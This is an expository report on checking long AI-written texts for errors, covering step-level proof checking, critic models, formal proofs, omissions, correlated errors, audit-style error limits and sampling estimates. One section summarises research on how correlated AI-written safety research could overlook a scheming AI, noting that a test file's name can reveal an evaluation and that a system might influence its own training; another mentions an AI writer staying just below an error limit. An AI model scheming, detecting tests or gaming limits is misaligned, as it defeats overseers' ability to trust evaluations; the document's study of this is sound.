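Outside evidence is often of little use for checking a step in an argument, because the checker needs to know whether the step follows from the earlier ones. Suppose the fourth step of a proof wrongly concludes that x cannot be zero, and the fifth step divides by x. A checker that takes the fourth step as given will accept the fifth. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that a single wrong step can make a whole proof unsound even if the rest of its steps are locally valid. Something similar can happen in the 300-claim report if the AI system reads the wrong table in a study and then copies every number from it correctly.

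Researchers therefore often test whether a checker can find the first wrong step. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) includes a prompt for a model to read a solution from the beginning and stop at the first step that is wrong or unjustified. People can usually agree on the first error more easily than on later ones, which may be wrong only because they depend on the first. In training, process reward models similarly score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer.

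A *critic model* explains in words what is wrong with a text. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes an early experiment from 2022 in which people who saw a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries than they did without help. In 2024, OpenAI researchers trained critics of computer code, known as CriticGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into model-written code, and the researchers used the results as training examples. Because the researchers know where each inserted error is, they can tell whether a critic has found it or flagged something else.

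FindTheFlaws uses inserted errors as well as errors that models made by themselves. Its five datasets contain:

- 95 problems from mathematics, science and related fields, each with a correct and a corrupted solution;
- 191 graduate-level science questions, each with a correct solution and a deceptive one that experts reviewed and usually revised;
- 319 medical exam questions with answers from a GPT-4 model, which clinicians assessed;
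- 648 programming problems, about half of them with a bug in the solution;
- 452 AI-written arguments about law, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, with expert comments on every sentence.

OpenAI's o3-mini was one of the two strongest models overall. The table shows how often it rejected flawed solutions, how often it rejected correct ones, and how often it identified the error the experts described.

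| Material | Flawed solutions rejected | Correct solutions rejected | Error identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and related fields | 99% | 23% | 75% |
| Graduate-level science | 96% | 45% | 62% |
| Medical exam answers | 78% | 0% | 66% |
| Program code | 98% | 3% | not measured |

On the science questions, o3-mini rejected nearly every flawed solution, but it also rejected almost half of the correct ones, so a rejection alone was weak evidence of a flaw. It identified the actual error in only 62% of the flawed solutions, which suggests that it rejected many of them for the wrong reason. However, another AI model judged whether o3-mini's explanations matched the experts', and it may have made some mistakes.

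Most of these errors lead to a wrong final answer, so they are not small. One group of 314 arguments about computer code is closer to the problem of accumulated error, because each argument reaches the right verdict on whether a program works, but for faulty reasons. The best model, again o3-mini, identified the fault in 24% of them, and the human baseline was 26%. The low human figure suggests that people may not agree on what the fault is. But when Recchia and colleagues looked at common failures, they found that both people and models often missed subtle errors in arguments with a correct conclusion. This is worrying for anyone who checks a long text, since most small errors are in passages that otherwise seem right.

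Experts also disagree about what counts as an error. In the arguments about surgery, only one of the two reviewers objected to a sentence in 479 of 2,383 cases (20%). A checker's recall and false-alarm rate are hard to interpret for claims that experts disagree about.

Recchia and colleagues tested models from early 2025 or before. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind ElementCheck) found that newer models still often noticed an error in a proof without finding where it was. It tested them on 550 problems with proofs written by GPT-4o, in which experts had marked the first wrong step of each faulty proof. On 350 olympiad problems, GPT-5.4 correctly judged whether the proof contained an error 88% of the time, but it identified the first wrong step, or accepted a correct proof, only 72% of the time. On the same two measures, Claude Opus 4.6 scored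 89% and 72%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 83% and 71%.

Splitting a proof into self-contained parts can help a model check it. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a model rewrite a proof as a series of modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and proof in ordinary language. The model then checks each module separately, assuming the conclusions of any other modules that module relies on. No module may depend on itself through a chain of others, which rules out circular arguments.

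One of their examples is a proof for a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. One result in the proof is that a certain set cannot contain both a number and its negative. A later step uses this result as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. The mistake is easy to miss in a long proof, but much easier to see when the exact wording of the earlier result is next to the step that uses it.

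With GPT-5.4 mini, the modular method and an ordinary check of the whole proof both found around 90% of the wrong steps in competition proofs after several runs, but the modular method raised fewer false alarms. It also found considerably more errors than the ordinary check in 100 research papers with 109 known errors that their authors had later corrected. The advantage in longer texts makes sense because a module stays short however long the proof is.

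Barkallah and colleagues reject a proof if any one of several runs finds an error in it. Additional runs can only add reported errors, so recall and false alarms both rise. If the runs of the checker in the 300-claim example were independent, a second run would raise the number of errors found from 18 to about 25, and the number of correct claims flagged from 13 or 14 to about 26. But a second run by the same model will tend to miss the same errors as the first, so recall would rise less.

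### Machine-checked proofs

Lean is a computer language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, the part that checks proofs, accepts a proof only if the proof establishes the formal statement according to Lean's rules. Small errors therefore have practically no chance of accumulating between the steps of an accepted proof.

The formal statement may still differ in meaning from the claim in the text. For example, the claim might be that a program sorts any list of numbers, while the formal statement requires only that the program's output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies that statement, so Lean could accept a proof of it even though the program sorts nothing. A translation can also leave out an assumption, add a new one, or reverse an implication.

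A formal proof may also avoid the step that needs checking. If a text argues from A to B and then from B to C, a proof that C follows from A does not show that either step is right. FaithSieve tries to prevent both problems. It breaks a proof into small steps and translates selected steps into Lean. Before it uses the result, a language model scores how well each translation preserves the original meaning:

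score = √(premises × conclusion) × overall meaning

Each part of the score ranges from 0 to 1. If a translation keeps only half of the necessary assumptions but is otherwise perfect, its score is √0.5, or about 0.71. When the score or an important part of it is too low, the system revises the translation. If that does not help, it treats the result as inconclusive. It also treats the result as inconclusive when Lean fails to find a proof in time, because a failed search does not mean that the step is wrong.

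With GPT-5.4, FaithSieve gave the exact right answer on 81% of the olympiad problems, compared with 72% when the model judged the proofs directly. Accuracy fell to 71% when Wang and colleagues relaxed the meaning check, so formal proofs of badly translated statements gave no benefit. It fell to 61% when the system used the original large steps instead of small ones. A language model does the meaning check and can make mistakes, so a formal proof does not guarantee that the statement was translated correctly.

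Machine-checked proofs are also hard to produce for new research. Barkallah and colleagues note that the existing formal libraries lack much of modern mathematics, and that translating a research result can take experts months or years even with considerable help from AI. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an AI model, only some of which had formal proofs. If a manuscript has a complete formal proof, a reader can concentrate on whether the formal statement matches the claimed result, but someone still has to check the arguments in the other manuscripts step by step.

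A formal proof would do little to verify the 300-claim report. Lean could confirm that 66 is a majority of 99, but someone would still have to read study 41 to find out whether it supports the treatment.

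## What claim-by-claim checking misses

Even if a checker goes through all 300 claims in the AI-written review and finds nothing wrong, the recommendation could still be wrong. The checker may have overlooked some false claims. Other faults are too slight for it to report, or are not in any single claim.

### Errors too slight to report

Every checker needs a threshold for what it reports. The correction system of Carnerero-Cano and colleagues labels a claim false if the estimated probability that it is true falls below 50%. Suppose a checker applies this rule to the 66 verdicts in favour of the treatment and gives each a 75% chance of being right. It reports no errors. But if those probabilities are accurate, only 49.5 of the 66 verdicts are right on average, and a majority needs 50. If the errors are independent and the 33 unfavourable verdicts are right, the recommendation is about as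 likely to be wrong as right.

A checker can report few errors because of its instructions rather than because the text is good. Wan and Chen ran the same AI judge twice on 20 stories of about 10,000 words each, with instructions to report only contradictions that appeared after a marker in the text. In the first run the stories had no marker, and in the second the marker put every chapter in scope. The judge reported nearly three times as many contradictions in the second run, and about the same share were genuine. Of all the errors Wan and Chen confirmed from either run, the judge found about 38% in the first and 91% in the second. This is an extreme case, because the instructions made little sense without a marker.

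The best remedy is probably to have the checker give a probability for every claim and add these up, instead of counting only the claims it rejects. In the example, the total of 49.5 would show that the majority is in doubt. Accurate probabilities are hard to get, as EAVer's unreliable confidence ratings showed. Even without them, a checker can record whether each doubt concerns a favourable or an unfavourable verdict. This matters because 66 slight doubts about favourable verdicts are more worrying than 66 spread across both kinds.

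### Errors with no single location

Suppose 30 of the 99 studies had mixed results, in which the treatment missed the study's main target but did well on a secondary one. The AI system counts 17 of these as favourable and 13 as unfavourable, and the review never says what counts as support. A checker looking at any one of the 30 verdicts can find a reason to accept it. But if the AI system had counted every mixed result as unfavourable, 49 studies would support the treatment, and if it had counted every one as favourable, 79 would. The recommendation depends on a rule that the AI system applied inconsistently, even though no single sentence in the review is clearly wrong.

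There is little direct evidence on how often checkers miss accumulated small errors, partly because most test sets place each error in a particular sentence or step. OpenAI acknowledged this limitation in its work on CriticGPT, which focused on errors that a reader can point to in one place.

A checker has a better chance of finding the pattern if it sorts the claims by kind rather than checking them in page order. With the 30 mixed results together, it can test whether any single rule would produce these verdicts, and whether it would have accepted the opposite verdict on the same evidence. If it would have accepted the opposite verdict for most of them, the review needs to state a rule and show how the count changes under other rules. This works only if someone suspects the right pattern, because the same 99 verdicts could be sorted by country, sponsor, trial length or many other things.

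### Omission, emphasis and selection

A review can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, for example by leaving out dozens of unfavourable studies. It can also include every study and mislead by emphasis. The AI system might describe the favourable studies in detail and cover the rest in a single sentence near the end. A claim-by-claim checker would pass both reviews because it checks only the claims they contain.

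Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, argue that the problem is treating an answer as a list of independent yes-or-no facts. Even the few systems that measure how many expected facts an answer includes usually check each fact separately. This works badly for open-ended questions. If someone asks which traditional dishes use a certain ingredient, a good answer has to name enough dishes, but it doesn't have to include any particular one.

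A list of separate facts can also miss a pattern across them. In one of their examples, cooks make a dish with several different meats, and the useful point is that the meat is nearly always red. In the 300-claim report, the favourable results might come almost entirely from trials shorter than three months. The report could give the length of every trial correctly and never mention this pattern, although it is what a doctor considering long-term treatment would most want to know.

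Their remedy starts with a structured description of what a good answer should contain. It can include single facts, lists that must be complete, lists where some items are enough, sequences of steps, and relationships between things. Fixed rules then turn this description into simple checks for an AI judge. For a short list of seven acceptable dishes, the rules produce one important check that the answer names at least two, and a less important check for each dish. A sequence also gets a check on its order, and a pattern gets its own check.

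The final product is still a flat list of yes-or-no checks. Chen and colleagues keep this simple format because AI judges apply it more consistently than complicated criteria. They object to lists that only check facts one by one.

The judge can mark each check as met, partly met, missing or contradicted. If M, P, S and C are the numbers of checks with each result, the score is:

(M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + S + 2C)

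Suppose an answer meets six checks, partly meets two and misses two. Its score is 7/10, or 0.7. If it contradicts the last two instead of omitting them, the score falls to 3/12, or 0.25. The system calculates separate scores for essential, valuable and background content and combines them with weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, so many trivial facts cannot make up for a missing essential one.

GAMUT, the benchmark that Chen and colleagues built in this way, has 1,813 questions about things a person might see through smart glasses. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.7%. That model had helped draft the questions and marking criteria, which may have favoured it, although human annotators revised them. Scores were higher on a text-only version, so part of the shortfall comes from failing to recognise what is in the picture. The result suggests that models leave out a good deal, but it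 doesn't estimate how much a literature review would omit.

A useful check on the 300-claim report might be whether it covers at least 90% of the completed trials in a public registry. Another might be whether it states how many of the favourable trials lasted less than three months. Someone has to write these checks without relying on the AI system's own selection, and that person can have gaps in their knowledge too. If both the AI system and the person miss a group of unpublished trials, the report will pass without them.

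### Errors between claims

Two claims can each look right alone but mislead when read together. In the 300-claim report, "recovery" might mean six months without symptoms early on and any improvement on a questionnaire forty studies later. Each figure matches its study, but averaging the two kinds gives a number with no clear meaning. Order can matter too. If relapses in one study fell before the doctors raised the dose, a summary that mentions the higher dose first suggests that it caused the fall. Chen and colleagues make the same argument against checking facts separately, because an answer can state every event correctly but in the wrong order.

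Comparing every pair of claims in a text with 300 claims would take 44,850 comparisons and would still miss some contradictions. Suppose the review says in different places that it covers 98 studies, that 66 support the treatment and that 33 do not. Any two of these statements could be true together, but all three cannot, because 66 and 33 add up to 99.

A checker that reads the whole text at once can avoid the separate comparisons, provided it retains the early pages when it reaches the late ones. Wan and Chen tested this by planting 120 pairs of contradictory statements in AI-written stories. The later statement was always in the part that the judge had to check, usually the last 10,000 words or so, and the earlier one was up to about 101,000 words away. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reported all 120 contradictions, 119 of them under the right category, and distance made no measurable difference.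 But in an earlier test with a weaker judge, recall fell from 93% in stories of 10,000 to 20,000 words to 53% in stories of 50,000 to 100,000.

The planted statements were explicit and easy to notice, so the test provides little evidence about subtler contradictions. It also did not include words that gradually change their meaning. The judge raised many false alarms. When Wan and Chen planted 24 pairs of consistent statements, the judge reported six pairs as contradictions of the type it was looking for. It reported 79% of the 24 pairs as some kind of error, mostly because the added sentences did not match the story's style.

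The judge also counted the same error several times. It could choose from 19 types of error, and on average it reported a planted contradiction under about four of them. A change in a character's age might count as a wrong number, a memory error and a timeline error. If a checker did this with the 300-claim report, a list of 20 errors might come from only five mistakes. To count the mistakes in a text, a reader first has to group the reported errors by cause.

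Preventing such errors may be easier than finding them later. In stories of about 20,000 words by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the judge found 8.4 contradictions per 10,000 words when the writing system kept a record of characters and events and could reread earlier chapters. It found 9.4 without the record and 9.8 without the rereading. A review could keep a similar record of its definitions and counting rules, which a checker could compare with each study's entry. The improvement in the stories was modest, though, and most contradictions remained.

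### Repeated checks and shared blind spots

A common way to make an AI checker more reliable is to run it several times and take a majority vote. The checker in the earlier example finds 18 of the 30 errors in the 300-claim report and flags 13 or 14 correct claims. If its mistakes are random, a vote over three runs mainly reduces false alarms, cutting them to about two while raising the number of errors found only to about 19.

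If the checker finds the same 18 of 30 errors every time, running it again won't find the other 12. Taking a majority vote across runs can even make slight errors harder to find. If each run has a 20% chance of noticing an error, at least two out of three runs will notice it only about 10% of the time.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied a systematic mistake of this kind in *Not as Sweet by Another Name*. They gave four commercial AI services the same material in four file formats: plain text, Markdown (text with simple formatting marks), and JSON and CSV (two formats for structured data). They asked for decisions, such as which patient should have priority or whether a bank customer would fail to repay. In about 41% of cases, the decision differed between at least two of the formats.

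The researchers tried a majority vote over three runs on two of the four sets of cases, one of medical exam questions and one of patient records. Without voting, the decision depended on the format in about 44% of these cases, and the paper reports that voting lowered this share by an average of 7.08 percentage points. That average seems wrong, because the paper describes a rise of 4.27 points for Alibaba's service on the exam questions but the average includes it as a fall. With the sign corrected, the average reduction is about 6 points, so the conclusion that voting helps only a little still holds.

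Converting each document to the format that had worked best for that service and task lowered the figure by 44 points, to almost zero. This comparison overstates the benefit of conversion, because once every document is in the same format there are no format differences left to measure. Accuracy is better evidence that conversion helps. OpenAI's service was right on 70% of the patient records in CSV and 99% in Markdown, so conversion removed a cause of error that repeated runs would have left in place.

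Agreement between two runs can also hide differences in the evidence they cite. When a change of format led a service to cite substantially different evidence, it still reached the same decision in 36% of cases. Two runs can also have similar average accuracy but make different mistakes. Anthropic's service was right on 55% of the exam questions in Markdown and 57% in JSON, but its answers differed on 16% of the questions.

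Zhang and colleagues used fairly old models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and tested decisions rather than error-finding. Current checkers may be much less sensitive to file formats. But a vote across runs cannot correct a mistake that most of them share, however good the model is. If extracting the results table from study 41 shifts the column headings, a checker may read the placebo group's figures as the treated group's every time. Checking the claim once against the original page would help more than checking it ten times against the extracted table.

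Human reviewers can also share blind spots. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes human judges' biases as highly correlated, both over time and between judges. Three doctors with the same training might all accept the defective questionnaire that 20 of the favourable studies used.

### How correct papers can support a wrong conclusion

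The problem of shared mistakes is at the centre of the argument by Bowkis and colleagues that a body of AI-written research can mislead even if no single paper is wrong. They are concerned with a plan in which AI systems do a growing share of the research on whether the next, more capable AI system is safe. They assume that the AI researchers are not trying to deceive anyone. The part of their argument that concerns correlated evidence runs roughly as follows:

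1. Before a developer releases a new AI system, it needs an overall estimate of the risk that the system is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden goal. The estimate has to be accurate as well as low.
2. Nobody can safely measure this risk directly, because that would mean giving the system a real opportunity to do serious harm. Researchers have to use indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models.
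3. No single piece of this evidence is likely to settle the question, so the estimate has to combine many pieces.
4. The uncertainties in these pieces are correlated, because the papers share assumptions and methods, the AI systems that write them share training, and the human reviewers share biases.
5. People are bad at judging how strong such correlations are, and an AI system that learns from their judgements will probably be bad at it too.
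6. Anyone who underestimates the correlations will be too confident in the combined estimate, even if each paper is correct within its stated uncertainty.

Even a small chance that several papers share a false assumption can greatly weaken their combined evidence. Suppose an assessor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a new AI system is scheming. Ten papers each report a test that a safe system always passes and a scheming system passes half the time, and the new system passes all ten. If the tests are independent, a scheming system would pass all ten only once in 1,024 attempts, so the probability that the new system is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten tests rely on the same false assumption, in which case a scheming system would pass every one. The probability of scheming is then about 9%, and a thousand more papers with the same assumption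 would hardly lower it.

Some correlations are easy to find, for example when two papers use the same technique. Others involve whole groups of papers in which no two seem related. A correlation can also appear suddenly. If a new AI system learned to influence its own training, every paper that assumed this was impossible would fail at the same time.

Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human research has the same fault, but they expect it to be worse in AI-written research. AI systems that share training may make mistakes that are more alike than those of human researchers, and they can produce far more papers than anyone can compare. They may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a test file named "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the AI system that it is being tested. Some future arguments may be too hard for people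 to follow, and training on human approval may leave mainly the errors that people do not notice.

The evidence for these reasons is uneven. There is good evidence that different models make similar mistakes, for example in forecasting, but the concern about arguments that people cannot follow is mostly about systems that do not exist yet. Bowkis and colleagues say only that AI-written research could contain more errors after human review than comparable human research, and do not estimate how strong the correlations are.

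A second objection is that science usually corrects its mistakes. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, but later experiments and theory led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues accept that this works well when ideas are easy to test, but point out that it works less well in fields such as psychology. For AI safety, the decisive test of an overconfident estimate might be the release of a dangerous system. Researchers can learn from mistakes with weaker systems first, but methods that work on those may fail on more capable ones.

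This answer is strongest when the first serious mistake cannot be undone. The 300-claim report is an easier case because later trials would probably show that the treatment does not work. Patients would receive a useless treatment until then, but doctors could stop prescribing it once the results were known.

Relying on a few important papers avoids the correlations among hundreds, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that if an AI system chooses those papers, the reader has to trust its selection. Even if each part of the assessment is checked separately, someone still has to combine the results. Existing methods for supervising AI systems, including most forms of debate, have no satisfactory way to do this when the probabilities are correlated in complicated ways. A Bayesian belief network, a diagram that records how the probability of each statement depends on others, can partly help, but it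 can represent a shared assumption only if someone has noticed it. AISI lists as an open problem how to tell in practice whether two pieces of evidence are independent.

### Reviewing the whole text

Someone who reads the whole 300-claim report can ask questions that do not arise from any single claim, such as whether the AI system treated all the mixed results the same way and whether "recovery" means the same thing throughout. They can also ask how many of the favourable studies used the same questionnaire, and whether the recommendation would hold without those studies. Reviewing the whole text is the natural way to catch errors of this kind, but its reliability is known for only a few of them.

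Wan and Chen's results suggest that a good model is better at recalling a long text than at listing all its errors. Their judge reported too few contradictions when asked to list every one in a long story, but it found nearly all the planted ones when asked to report only on the last 10,000 words or so. A reviewer should therefore have access to the whole text but list the errors in only one part at a time. The 300-claim report is short enough to treat as one part, but the 99 studies behind it are not.

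Much less is known about omissions. The nearest equivalent in Wan and Chen's study is a plot thread that a story opens and never resolves. The judge searched the whole text for these and flagged about one in a 10,000-word story by GPT-5.6 Luna and about two in a 100,000-word story. The longer stories may have resolved more of their threads, or the judge may have missed more of the unresolved ones. The planted errors were all pairs of contradictory statements, so they don't show how reliably the judge detects unresolved threads.

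Asking a judge for a general verdict on the whole text is also likely to give inconsistent results. Chen and colleagues warn that a judge who has to weigh coverage, importance and order together falls back on an overall impression, which varies more than answers to specific questions. It is better to ask whether each unfavourable study gets at least a sentence than whether the review is balanced. But consistent answers can still be wrong, and specific questions reveal only the faults their writer thought of.

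Large bodies of research are even harder to check, because no person can read them in full. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an AI system could replace a large collection of papers with a few new ones that people can check. A second AI system would try to predict the original papers' conclusions from the new ones alone, and its success would show how much information the new papers had kept. This would make the collection easier to review, but it would not show that the original conclusions were right. If all the original papers shared a false assumption, the new ones could score well by repeating it.

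Bowkis and colleagues also propose an experiment that would test whole-text review directly. One team would have an AI system hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would try to find them with AI help. The results would show which kinds of error each kind of review misses, and how serious those errors are.

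## Estimating the errors that remain and deciding how many are too many

Almost any long text will still contain some errors after a careful check. Whoever decides whether to accept it needs to set an *error limit* in advance, which is the amount of error above which they will reject the text, and then estimate how much error remains.

Readers should set the error limit before checking the report, because the result can easily influence the limit they choose. If a check of the 300-claim report finds nine errors, a reader who already wants to use the recommendation may well decide that nine is acceptable, even though they might have chosen a limit of five before seeing the result.

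### How auditors set a limit

Auditors have a similar problem, because company accounts contain far more figures than they can check. They call an error *material* if correcting it would probably have changed or influenced the judgement of a reasonable person relying on the accounts. This definition appears in *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), which gives the views of staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

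Auditors often start with a percentage. *ISA (UK) 320 (Revised June 2016)* (2025), the UK Financial Reporting Council's version of an international auditing standard, mentions 5% of pre-tax profit as a possible figure for a manufacturer. The SEC staff accept a 5% rule only as a first step. A much smaller error can be material if it turns a loss into a profit or hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts. Similarly, a single wrong verdict can matter when a majority is narrow.

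The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450 (Revised June 2016)* (2025) requires auditors to judge uncorrected errors individually and together. An offsetting error is unlikely to make a material error harmless. If a company overstates its revenue and expenses by the same large amount, its profit is right but its accounts are still misleading.

Auditors also plan their work around a figure below the material amount, called *performance materiality*, to leave room for errors they do not find. The FRC uses the term *aggregation risk* for the chance that uncorrected and undetected errors together exceed the material amount, which is very close to the problem of accumulated error. In the 300-claim report, 17 wrongly favourable verdicts would reverse the recommendation. A reader might set the limit at ten, counting both the known errors and an estimate of the unknown ones, because the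 estimate could be too low.

Auditors list every error they find except those that are *clearly trivial*, which is a much stricter test than being immaterial. A clearly trivial error is inconsequential even in combination with others, and if there is any doubt, auditors list it. In the 300-claim report, a misspelt author's name would probably be clearly trivial, but a slightly generous verdict would not be, because 17 of them could change the recommendation.

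An error on the list can also be a reason to look for more. The FRC tells auditors to consider whether an error comes from an assumption or method that the company has used widely. If a verdict in the 300-claim report is wrong because the AI system ignored an age limit, the reader should correct it and also look for other studies with age limits.

### Errors carried over from earlier versions

An error in a company's accounts can carry over from one year to the next. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006) gives the example of a company that overstates a liability by $20 a year for five years. The *rollover* approach counts only the $20 added in the fifth year, while the *iron curtain* approach counts the whole $100 now on the balance sheet.

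Under the rollover approach, an error can keep growing as long as each year's addition is small. The iron curtain approach prevents this, but it doesn't count the error that correcting earlier years' mistakes causes in this year's expenses. If the company removes the whole $100 in the fifth year, its balance sheet is right, but $80 of the correction belongs to earlier years and makes this year's expenses too low. The SEC staff therefore want companies to use both approaches and to adjust their accounts if the error is material under either.

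The 300-claim report could go wrong in a similar way if the AI system updates it every year. Suppose each update wrongly changes four more verdicts from unfavourable to favourable. A reader who compares each edition only with the previous one sees four small changes, but after five years 20 verdicts are wrong, more than enough to reverse the recommendation. If the AI system then corrects all 20 at once, the number of favourable verdicts falls from 66 to 46. A reader who compares those two editions might mistake the corrections for new evidence against the treatment.

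### Why errors in a text are hard to add up

The comparison with auditing is limited, because an auditor can add a $20 error to a $30 error, but there is no obvious way to add a misprinted quality grade to a reversed verdict. Auditors have a milder version of this problem, because accounts include written explanations as well as amounts. The FRC accepts that errors in these explanations can't be added up, but still requires auditors to judge them together. It suggests asking whether the errors are persistent, and whether several of them affect a reader's understanding of the same matter. This leaves a lot to the auditor's judgement.

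The best substitute for money in measuring a text's errors is probably each error's effect on the conclusion. A reader who knows how the report combines its results can count errors in verdicts as votes, and measure errors in effect sizes by how far they move the average. The reader can then set a separate limit for each, such as ten wrongly favourable verdicts and a 2% error in the average effect. Neither measure works for an error such as misstating which patients the treatment is for, because no number of correct verdicts makes up for it.

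Numerical limits can also be abused. The SEC staff warn that investors would probably care if managers deliberately misstated earnings by just less than the usual percentage threshold. An error limit has the same weakness if the AI system writing the text has learned to stay just below it.

### Checking a random sample

The simplest way to estimate the remaining errors is to pick some claims at random and check them thoroughly. Suppose a person checks 60 of a report's 300 claims and finds nothing wrong. A random sample of that size would miss every error about 4% of the time if the report contained 14 errors, and slightly more than 5% of the time if it contained 13. The person can therefore say with 95% confidence that the report contains at most 13 errors.

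With no errors found in the 60 sampled claims, the upper limit of 13 errors is low enough to protect the recommendation. Even if all 13 were wrongly favourable verdicts, 53 of the 99 studies would still support the treatment. If one of the 60 claims turns out to be wrong, however, the upper limit rises to 21, and the sample no longer rules out a wrong recommendation.

A sample of 60 claims is also unlikely to be free of errors. At the 7.2% error rate in the AI-assisted review of eating disorder studies, it would contain about four on average. It makes more sense to sample the 66 favourable verdicts, because errors in these could reverse the recommendation, while errors in the unfavourable ones could only strengthen the case for the treatment. If the reader checks 20 of the 66 and finds no more than two wrong, they can rule out 17 or more wrong verdicts among the 66 with 95% confidence. A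 report with five wrong favourable verdicts would pass this test about 84% of the time. The reader can also give a higher chance of selection to claims that matter more to the conclusion.

These figures assume that the person judges every sampled claim correctly. If they recognise only 80% of the wrong claims, finding no errors in a sample of 60 leaves room for 16 errors instead of 13. The sample also has to be random, because the first 60 claims may be more accurate than the rest. And it only covers what the report contains, so it cannot show that the AI system left out 40 unfavourable studies.

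Checking a sample by hand can also help estimate how many errors an AI checker has missed. In the earlier example, a checker flags about 32 claims, of which 18 are wrong, and leaves 12 errors among the other 268. Suppose a person checks 60 of those 268 claims and finds three errors. The best estimate is then about 13 errors in the 268 claims, with a 95% interval from 4 to 34. That range is wide for so much work, but the estimate does not depend on any assumption about the checker.

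Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, show that this advantage is hard to get in any other way. They analyse systems in which several AI agents choose items for a person to judge, such as papers submitted to a conference. They prove that, without assumptions about the agents, only checks on the items the agents passed over can establish how many they missed. Agreement between the agents can't establish this, because they can agree just as well when they are all wrong as when they are all right.

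Reviewing only the claims the checker flagged is not enough to estimate the remaining errors either. If a person reviews only the 32 flagged claims and confirms 18 errors, the other 268 claims could contain anywhere from 0 to 268 errors, so the checker's recall could be anywhere from 6% to 100%.

The amount of checking depends on how accurate the estimate has to be and does not grow with the number of agents. In an example with 1,000 papers, Chang and Zhang calculate that a person who judges 192 of the 800 papers that no agent chose can estimate the number missed to within 50, with 95% confidence.

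### Planting errors

Another method is to plant known errors in a copy of the text and see how many the checker finds. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed this for computer programs in the early 1970s. Suppose a person plants 20 errors in a copy of the 300-claim report and the checker finds 12 of them, a recall of 60%. If the checker also finds 18 of the report's own errors, its estimated total is 18/0.6, or 30, so about 12 remain.

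*Auditing the Judge* gives a formula for turning recall into the error rate among the claims that nobody reviews:

remaining error rate = original error rate × (1 − recall) / (1 − share reviewed)

*Auditing the Judge* (2026) states this for AI-written answers, but it works equally well for claims. If 10% of 300 claims are wrong and reviewing 32 of them finds 60% of the errors (a recall of 60%), then 12 of the other 268 claims are wrong, or about 4.5%.

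Twenty planted errors are too few for a precise estimate. If the checker finds 12 of them, its true recall could plausibly be from 36% to 81%, which puts the total number of errors in the report between 22 and 50. With 100 planted errors and 60 found, the range for the total narrows to 26–36. Spreading the 100 errors over ten copies of the report would keep any one copy from having an unrealistic number of them.

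Published tests can also be too small to measure recall precisely. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) describes an experiment by Liu and Shah in which language models found the planted error in 7 of 13 computer science papers. That is a recall of 54%, but with so few papers the 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 81%.

A more serious problem is that planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. If the checker finds 16 of the 20 planted errors and 18 natural ones, its estimated recall is 80%, which implies a total of 22 or 23 natural errors, with four or five still to find. If its recall on natural errors is really 60%, the total is 30 and 12 remain.

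*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tests AI reviewers on errors that people could plausibly make, such as a wrong number, an exaggerated claim or a reversed trend. One kind of error changes a number in the abstract but leaves the correct number in the results, so a checker can find it by comparing the two passages. A wrongly favourable verdict in the 300-claim report may not contradict anything else in the report, so the checker would have to go back to the study to find it.

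The same doubt applies to *To Err Is Human*. Its checker found 60% of the planted mistakes, and it found 263 confirmed mistakes in the published papers. If it also found 60% of the mistakes in those papers, they contained about 438 and it missed about 175. If the planted mistakes were easier to find, it missed more.

The best way to reduce this problem is to plant errors that resemble natural ones, for example by reusing errors that people have found in earlier AI-written reviews. Expert revision can also help, as in the science questions of Recchia and colleagues. Estimating recall separately for each kind of error is also important. Suppose the checker finds 90% of planted numerical errors but only 30% of planted wrong verdicts. If equal numbers of each were planted, its overall recall is 60%. If it then finds 18 natural errors, nine of each kind, using the overall recall gives an estimated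 total of 30. Using the separate recalls gives an estimate of ten numerical errors and 30 wrong verdicts. By that estimate, the checker has missed 21 wrong verdicts, which could be enough to reverse the recommendation.

### Comparing what two reviewers find

If two reviewers check the same text separately, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose each finds 18 errors in the 300-claim report and 11 of these are the same. The second reviewer found 11 of the first reviewer's 18 errors, which suggests a recall of about 61%. If the 18 errors the second reviewer found are 61% of the total, the total is 18 × 18 / 11, or about 29. Together the reviewers found 25 different errors, so the estimate is that about four remain. The report in this example actually contains 30 errors, so five remain.

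*Capture-recapture*, a method biologists use to count animals, can also estimate how many errors remain in a document. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace it to Petersen, who estimated the number of fish migrating into a Danish fjord in 1896, and to Lincoln, who independently used it for waterfowl in 1930. Stephen Eick and colleagues at AT&T applied it to software inspections in 1992. Several people inspect the same document, and the overlap between their findings helps a manager decide whether to stop or continue. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable estimates.

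With only two reviewers, the uncertainty is considerable. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) uses a standard correction for small samples, known as the Chapman estimator. If the reviewers find a and b errors, with m in common, the estimated total is:

(a + 1)(b + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

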